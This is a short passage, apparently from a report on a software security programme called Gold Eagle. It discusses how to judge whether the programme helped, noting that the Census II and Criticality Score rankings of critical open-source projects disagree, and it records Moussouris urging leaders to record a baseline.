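An evaluator would also have to decide which ranking to use. Census II and the Criticality Score had so little in common that a programme could look well targeted by one and poorly targeted by the other. A fairer evaluation would use several lists and separately check whether users had installed the resulting fixes. Moussouris urged Gold Eagle's leaders to record a baseline at the start, saying that otherwise nobody would ever know whether the effort had helped.
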